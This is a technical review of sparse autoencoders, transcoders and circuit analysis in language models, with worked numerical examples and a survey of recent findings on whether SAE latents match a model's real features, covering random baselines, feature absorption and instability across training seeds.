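# Sparse autoencoders and full circuit analysis of large language models: the unsolved problems

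## How features and circuits are extracted from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers design the training process that sets its billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network answers a question or refuses a request. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover those steps from the network's weights and internal activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical test of understanding, which is that someone who knows the mechanisms should be able to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other goal with it, such as finer control.

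One review divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. Sparse autoencoders are used for the first step. Circuit analysis traces how the parts combine to produce an output. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and traced circuits for selected behaviours in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no one has yet explained an entire large model this way.

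### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, the vector that each token position carries through the model. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities for the next token.

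A layer usually has two blocks:

x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes an attention pattern, which sets how much the head takes from each earlier position, and separately computes what content to move. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden coordinates between the two matrices are called neurons, and their values on a given input are called activations.

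An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Google's Gemma-3-4B, a small model by current standards, has 34 layers, a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 10,240 neurons per MLP block (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*). Its MLP blocks have about 348,000 neurons in total.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, however, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

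### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpreting neurons one by one worked fairly well in parts of some image models, where researchers found neurons that respond to curves and to dog heads. It mostly fails in language models because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the explanation on which most later work rests. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the model itself represents and uses. The paper assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. According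 to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, although this causes interference between features.

The very small experiment behind the hypothesis used artificial features, each equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A network had to compress *n* features into *m* dimensions (h = Wx) and recover them (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)), with larger penalties for errors on the more important features. With five features and two dimensions, when the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it represented more than two. The same network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, at any level of sparsity.

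An example with five features in two dimensions shows why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. The feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, a readout along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far directions. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. But if feature 1 is off and both neighbours are active at strength 1, the readout for feature 1 is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, a false positive. Packing features this way works as long as such overlaps are rare.

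Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from this result to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in a space of two neurons. If the feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic even though the features don't overlap. The paper therefore defines superposition as requiring both that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

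When two sparse features are stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they get sparser, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Researchers still disagree about whether circuit analysis needs such features in place of plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) renewed the argument for using neurons.

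### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber dimensions and only a few are active at a time, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on another model's activations for this purpose. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

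z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent owns one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. The encoder and decoder have barely changed since; *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses almost the same equations for both.

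Gao and his OpenAI colleagues enforced sparsity with a TopK rule instead of a penalty. The rule keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

This example applies the TopK rule to the activation x = (3.1, 1.3, 1.4), with five latents and k = 2. To simplify the arithmetic, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all biases are zero.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder response to x | Value after TopK |
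|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The copy is 3.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.1, 1.14, 1.52). Subtracting it from x leaves the error term, (0, 0.16, −0.12), which has a squared length of 0.04. The model's later layers receive this error term as part of x, but an explanation in terms of latents 1 and 5 leaves it out.

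The L1 penalty also pulls every active latent below its proper value. In the same example, with λ = 0.1, lowering latent 1 from 3.1 to 3.05 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction loss but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training will lower it. Gao et al. give this effect as one of the reasons for using TopK.

The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" has 16 million latents and was trained on the residual stream of GPT-4 at a single layer, five sixths of the way up. At that size, many latents tend to die, meaning they stop activating on any input. In some of the paper's tests, up to 90% of latents died when no countermeasures were used. The largest SAE was trained with countermeasures, and 7% of its latents were dead.

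A low loss is only a proxy for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector, yet reveal no structure.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how an MLP block turns one set of activations into the next. A single SAE latent usually involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through an MLP block is hard, and any result holds only for the input studied.

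Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out an alternative. A transcoder has the architecture of an SAE and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Researchers can then replace the MLP block with the transcoder. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is now the product of two factors: the earlier latent's activation, and the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the activation is 1.9 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 0.95 on this input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights in this way to find which tokens most strongly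 activate one latent. The list included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they concluded that the latent fires mainly on Polish surnames, without looking at any example texts.

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each MLP block of Gemma-3-4B. Each transcoder has 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or 163,840 in total, and the TopK rule allows 48 of them to be active on any token.

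Anthropic's researchers changed where the latents write. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The copy of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the latent activations at layer ℓ′. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers, along with a sparsity penalty. The attraction is that models often seem to amplify the same signal over several layers in a row, and one cross-layer latent can stand for the whole chain. The price is a causal structure that differs from the model's own, since the model itself has no component that writes to many layers at once.

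Ameisen's team trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Swapping a model's MLP blocks for transcoders produces a replacement model, from which researchers build attribution graphs. Each graph shows which latents are active on one prompt and what effects they have.

### Measuring errors and intervening

The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If the squared error averages 0.8 and the activations have a variance of 4, the FVU is 0.2. A dictionary that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1.

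FVU weights errors in all directions equally, though errors in some directions may affect the model's output more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and check how the model's predictions change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change as Σ p log(p/q), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after the replacement, and it is zero when they are identical. For example, suppose the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the probability of all other tokens, counted as one outcome, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

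Ablation tests what a component does by replacing its activity with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. The result can understate the component's effect, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating an attention head that adds 10 to the correct answer's logit would lower the logit by only 3.

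Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, which allows narrower questions. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its activations are saved. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and completes it with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the probability of "Paris" jumps from, say, 0.01 to 0.7, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. The result doesn't show how the model processes what the two prompts have in common. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

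Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so restoring one component at a time misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so corrupting one at a time finds both. If C needs only one of the two, the results are reversed.

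### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The components may be attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or latents. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example, much simpler than real circuits, of how a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize".

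Researchers usually test whether a circuit's components are sufficient for the behaviour, and do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient set. Patching evidence covers only the kind of prompts used in the experiment, so a circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize" may be unrelated to how the model completes "Nobel Prize in".

### Features and latents

Much of the argument over these methods depends on the distinction between a feature, which belongs to the model, and a latent, which belongs to the dictionary trained on it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines a latent as a learned encoder–decoder component and a feature as a property that such components may capture. Usage varies. Sharkey and colleagues say "latent" for dictionary elements because "feature" already has several meanings, whereas Ameisen and colleagues choose to say "feature" for both because they think it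 better conveys the computational role of a transcoder's units.

The worked example shows that a dictionary can reconstruct an activation accurately even when its latents don't match the model's features. Suppose the model actually had three features active, one along each axis, with strengths 3.1, 1.3 and 1.4. With only two latents allowed, the dictionary covered the second and third features with latent 5, whose direction lies between them. The error was tiny, but latent 5 matches no feature the model uses. More data may not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A single feature can also be spread over several latents.

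There is also no agreed definition of "feature" to check against. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in the toy-model paper and wrote with one of them in mind. It defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron to, but nobody has such a model.

Shi and colleagues rank the evidence researchers collect by strength. The weakest evidence shows only that a property can be read from the activations. The strongest is an explanation of the network's computation, which requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. A good verbal label for a latent is much weaker evidence than that, because a network does not necessarily use everything that people can read out of it.

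### What a full circuit analysis would need

Sharkey et al. set the standard that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Explaining one behaviour on one set of prompts falls far short of that. To meet the standard, an analysis of a whole model would have to satisfy six requirements.

1. Its units belong to the model. The latents, neurons or other parts that appear in the explanation correspond to features the model uses, and changing one of them changes behaviour in the way its description implies.
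2. It leaves little unexplained. The error terms are small, both as a share of variance and in their effect on the model's predictions, and they do not contain the very step that the analyst set out to explain.
3. Its circuits compute as the model does. Matching outputs is not enough for this: a table of memorised sums agrees with an adding machine on every sum in the table. Ameisen and his co-authors speak of mechanistic faithfulness, and they test for it by disturbing the replacement model and the original in the same way and comparing what follows.
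4. It does not depend on the analyst's choices. A second team with another random seed, dictionary size or method of ablation would arrive at the same account, or at one that translates into it.
5. It reaches across the whole model. This means attention patterns as well as MLP blocks, latents whose silence matters as well as those that fire, and behaviours that nobody thought to look for.
6. Its cost is affordable. The dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself, and after training it someone still has to label the latents and read the circuits. A larger dictionary is also the most direct way to shrink the error term, so money saved on the dictionary tends to come back as unexplained remainder.

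## Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that dictionaries with wrong or even random directions can do surprisingly well on the two criteria that persuaded many researchers that an SAE's latents are the model's own features. An SAE reconstructs activations well even though only a few latents may be active at a time, and people can say what most of the latents respond to. It seemed unlikely that both would be true if the directions were wrong.

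### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so checking an SAE's dictionary against the true features requires artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength. The researchers trained four types of SAE on this data, all with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so both settings matched the way the data was made.

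The four types differ mainly in how they set latents to zero. One uses the TopK rule, and BatchTopK applies the same kind of limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries, mainly to remedy absorption, a fault explained below.

Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, and measured recovery by finding the latent with the most similar direction to each true feature. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data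 contained enough information to find them. The researchers think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Real features are probably not equally common. In a second version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples adds almost nothing to the average error in the training loss.

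Another test in the same paper suggests that reconstruction better than 67% or 71% would not necessarily have brought the SAEs much closer to the true features. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated with each other, a BatchTopK SAE and a TopK SAE reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 89% and 90% of the variance. But the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE, compared with 0.64 for the TopK SAE.

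It is less clear how far the toy result applies to language models. The toy features point in random directions, whereas a trained network may space its features out to limit interference, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. That spacing could make the features easier to recover. Still, the toy result is a clear case of good reconstruction without correct features, so good reconstruction alone does not show that the features are correct.

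### Automated interpretability scores and random baselines

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. In the version Korznikov's team used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 new texts, 50 on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it does not. The automated interpretability score is the share of texts that the second copy sorts correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

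To test how informative such scores are, the team built dictionaries that could not learn properly. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents and was built for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

- In the frozen-decoder version, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, each latent's response to the input is a fixed random projection, and only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.
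- In the soft-frozen version, decoder directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The fully trained BatchTopK dictionary had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. The table gives three other common scores for the same type of SAE with an average of 160 active latents.

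| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the programming language of a snippet. Causal editing swaps latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. The edit should change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

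Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, which somewhat overstates how well the baselines perform. No single baseline in the table does well on every measure. Across several models, layers and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen condition is also looser than it sounds. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, so a soft-frozen latent could lean quite far towards a real feature. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which cuts that 0.6 to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The loose limit therefore explains only part of the result, and the scores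 are too easy to get with directions that training has barely shaped. The paper presents this as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

The same problem is clearer in untrained language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, yet the SAEs' latents can receive plausible automatic explanations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 and also obtained high scores.

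A likely reason is that text itself is structured. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so a latent that fires on that word will get an accurate description. A high score therefore shows that a latent's activity follows a describable pattern in the text, but it is not evidence that the model has learned the pattern or uses it.

The descriptions can also be wrong in ways that the score misses. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made 80 artificial latents and compared each one's correct description with a false one that swapped strong activations for medium ones. Methods that test only whether a latent fires scored the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80, because both descriptions predict activity on the same texts. In Zhang and Wang's own method, a language model ranks three texts on which the latent has low, medium and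 high activation. This method scored the correct description higher for all 80.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also find something real but divide it unhelpfully. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary may have no latent for punctuation in general, even if that is the feature the model uses.

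With feature absorption, the general latent survives but has holes in it. It stops firing in certain cases because a more specific latent has taken them over. The sparsity penalty rewards this, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with L", with direction (1, 0), and another for the word "lemon", with direction (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) on "lamp" and (1, 1) on "lemon". Two different dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

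| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "lamp" | latent 1 at 1 | latent 1 at 1 |
| Active on "lemon" | latent 1 at 1, latent 2 at 1 | latent 2 at 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty on "lemon" (λ = 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Dictionary A contains the true features, but B has the lower loss, so training will favour B. An encoder can easily produce B's pattern by having latent 1 read the activation along (1, −1), which gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lemon". A TopK rule also favours B because B leaves a slot free for another latent.

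Latent 1 in dictionary B fires on "lamp", "ladder" and "lunch", so someone inspecting it will label it "starts with L". The label is right for nearly every text on which the latent fires, but the latent doesn't fire on "lemon". If that person switches latent 1 off to test whether the model relies on first letters, the output for "lemon" won't change, and they would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model spells "lemon" in some other way.

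*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured feature splitting and absorption using the first letters of words in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It used *k*-sparse probes, simple classifiers that may use only *k* latents. A letter feature has split if a second latent makes the probe clearly better at recognising words that start with that letter. In one SAE, this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. The absorption rate, which measures how often other latents take over from the main letter latents, was higher in wider or sparser SAEs. This is a problem for analysing a whole model, because researchers usually widen SAEs to cover more features and rely on sparsity to keep explanations readable.

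The amount of absorption depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a scale where 100 would mean no absorption. A Matryoshka SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, scored 86.1 with 20 active latents and 97.4 with 160.

Splitting also raises the question of which dictionary size is correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that no size is, and that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning roughly a complete and unique set of parts that cannot be broken down further. They found that the latents change with dictionary size. They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, the meta-SAE could often rebuild a latent as a sparse mixture of more basic ones.

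Such mixtures can arise from the same arithmetic as in the lemon example. If redness and triangles often occur together, one latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for the colour and the shape. A larger dictionary may therefore contain both finer parts and new combinations, rather than just the entries of a smaller one plus some extras. The analyst's choice of size decides which ones appear.

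### Matryoshka SAEs and masked training

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first uses a small group of latents, the next uses a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

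In the lemon example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only latent 1. In dictionary A, latent 1 fires on "lemon" and reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1. In dictionary B, latent 1 does not fire, and the squared error is 2. B's reconstruction error is higher by 1 and its sparsity penalty is lower by only 0.06, so B, the absorbing solution, no longer has the lower total loss.

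In practice too, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B show much less absorption, splitting and composition than other types on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, according to Martin-Linares and Ling. But an SAE with less absorption can still fail to find the right features. On the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, the Matryoshka SAE's latents were less similar to the true features than those of the other three types were, with an average similarity of only 0.31 at 20 active latents.

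Narayanaswamy and colleagues changed the training data instead. They replaced each token with "..." with 30% probability before the language model processed the text, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to break up features that usually occur together, so that the SAE can't rely on the combination. On Pythia-160M with 20 active latents, masking raised the absorption score of a Matryoshka SAE from 86.1 to 88.5, where a higher score means less absorption. On Gemma-2-2B the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6, but with 80 active latents it fell from 99.0 to 97.3. Heavier masking reduced absorption further but worsened reconstruction. With half of all tokens masked, explained variance on Pythia dropped from 72.2% to 69.5%.

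Masking may not help much with first letters. It can separate features that happen to occur together, but not features where one implies the other, and every "lemon" starts with L no matter how much of the surrounding text is missing.

Neither remedy guarantees that two training runs will produce the same latents. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a reusable core of latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the latents that mattered most for the model's next-token loss, and restarted training with those latents' encoder directions copied over and frozen. After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents in each dictionary, 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two cycles. Because each cycle inherited the previous core's encoder directions, this shows that the latents stayed useful, but not that independent runs would rediscover them.

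### How many latents recur with another random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. If the latents are the model's features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

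SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, and only 30% on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. The cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents could count as shared without having nearly identical directions. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

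Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not provide an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

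The agreement rises with longer training and falls with larger dictionaries. It is also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which is surprising because TopK was the best at finding the true features in the toy experiments. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage there came from the simplified data, since frozen TopK dictionaries did about as well as trained ones on real activations.

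Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that a similar latent appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that one appeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose probably comes from the matching rule, because Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions. Their dictionaries were also smaller, which tends to increase agreement.

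Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability scores fail to do. The share of stable latents collapsed in SAEs trained on the random GPT-2. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than those scores that a latent reflects something the model has learned. It doesn't prove that the latent is a feature, because a flaw that lowers the training loss can recur with every seed. In the lemon example, the loss favors dictionary B in every run.

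More training data helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov's team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early in this range, but the latents matched much more slowly. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. More data did not consistently reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often showed less absorption than the reference.

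These matches may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has thousands of positions, so this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

Their paper also proves that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will learn the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary and that there is only one such dictionary, apart from the order of the latents. Both assumptions are doubtful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima in the loss where training can end up, and more data alone doesn't remove these.

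### Whether different dictionaries span the same subspaces

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because two SAEs might cover the same region of activation space with different latents, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this. Each SAE's unstable latents concentrate in a lower-dimensional region than its stable ones, and that region is much the same from seed to seed. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents account for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as they account for those of the first.

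They also found that unstable latents matter less than stable ones. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and respond more often to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction far less. They also pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most. After brief extra training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE.

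This is a good reply to the charge that unstable latents are noise, but a much weaker defence of the claim that they are features. The clearest illustration is an experiment in the same paper. Gerasimov's team created artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs did find the plane containing those features.

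In GPT-2 the shared region is also far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in this region therefore tells us very little about what it does. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way. In circuit analysis, labels, interventions and graph nodes all refer to individual latents. If only the subspace is reproducible, an explanation has to treat it as one unit, which loses the fine detail that people train SAEs to find. Concepts that a model represents as curves or surfaces raise a similar ambiguity.

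### The latents that carry the most weight

Most averages in this field count every latent equally, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang took this up with an evaluation of more than 600 SAEs. They start from the purpose of a dictionary, which in their view is to supply "atomic interpretable units", meaning basic units to which an explanation can assign causes without dividing them further. From this they derive five criteria:

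1. Different latents do not duplicate each other.
2. The dictionary covers all the relevant concepts.
3. Each latent stands for one concept.
4. No latents are dead.
5. Only a few latents are active on any one input.

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. If three latents fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs, they account for more than 30%.

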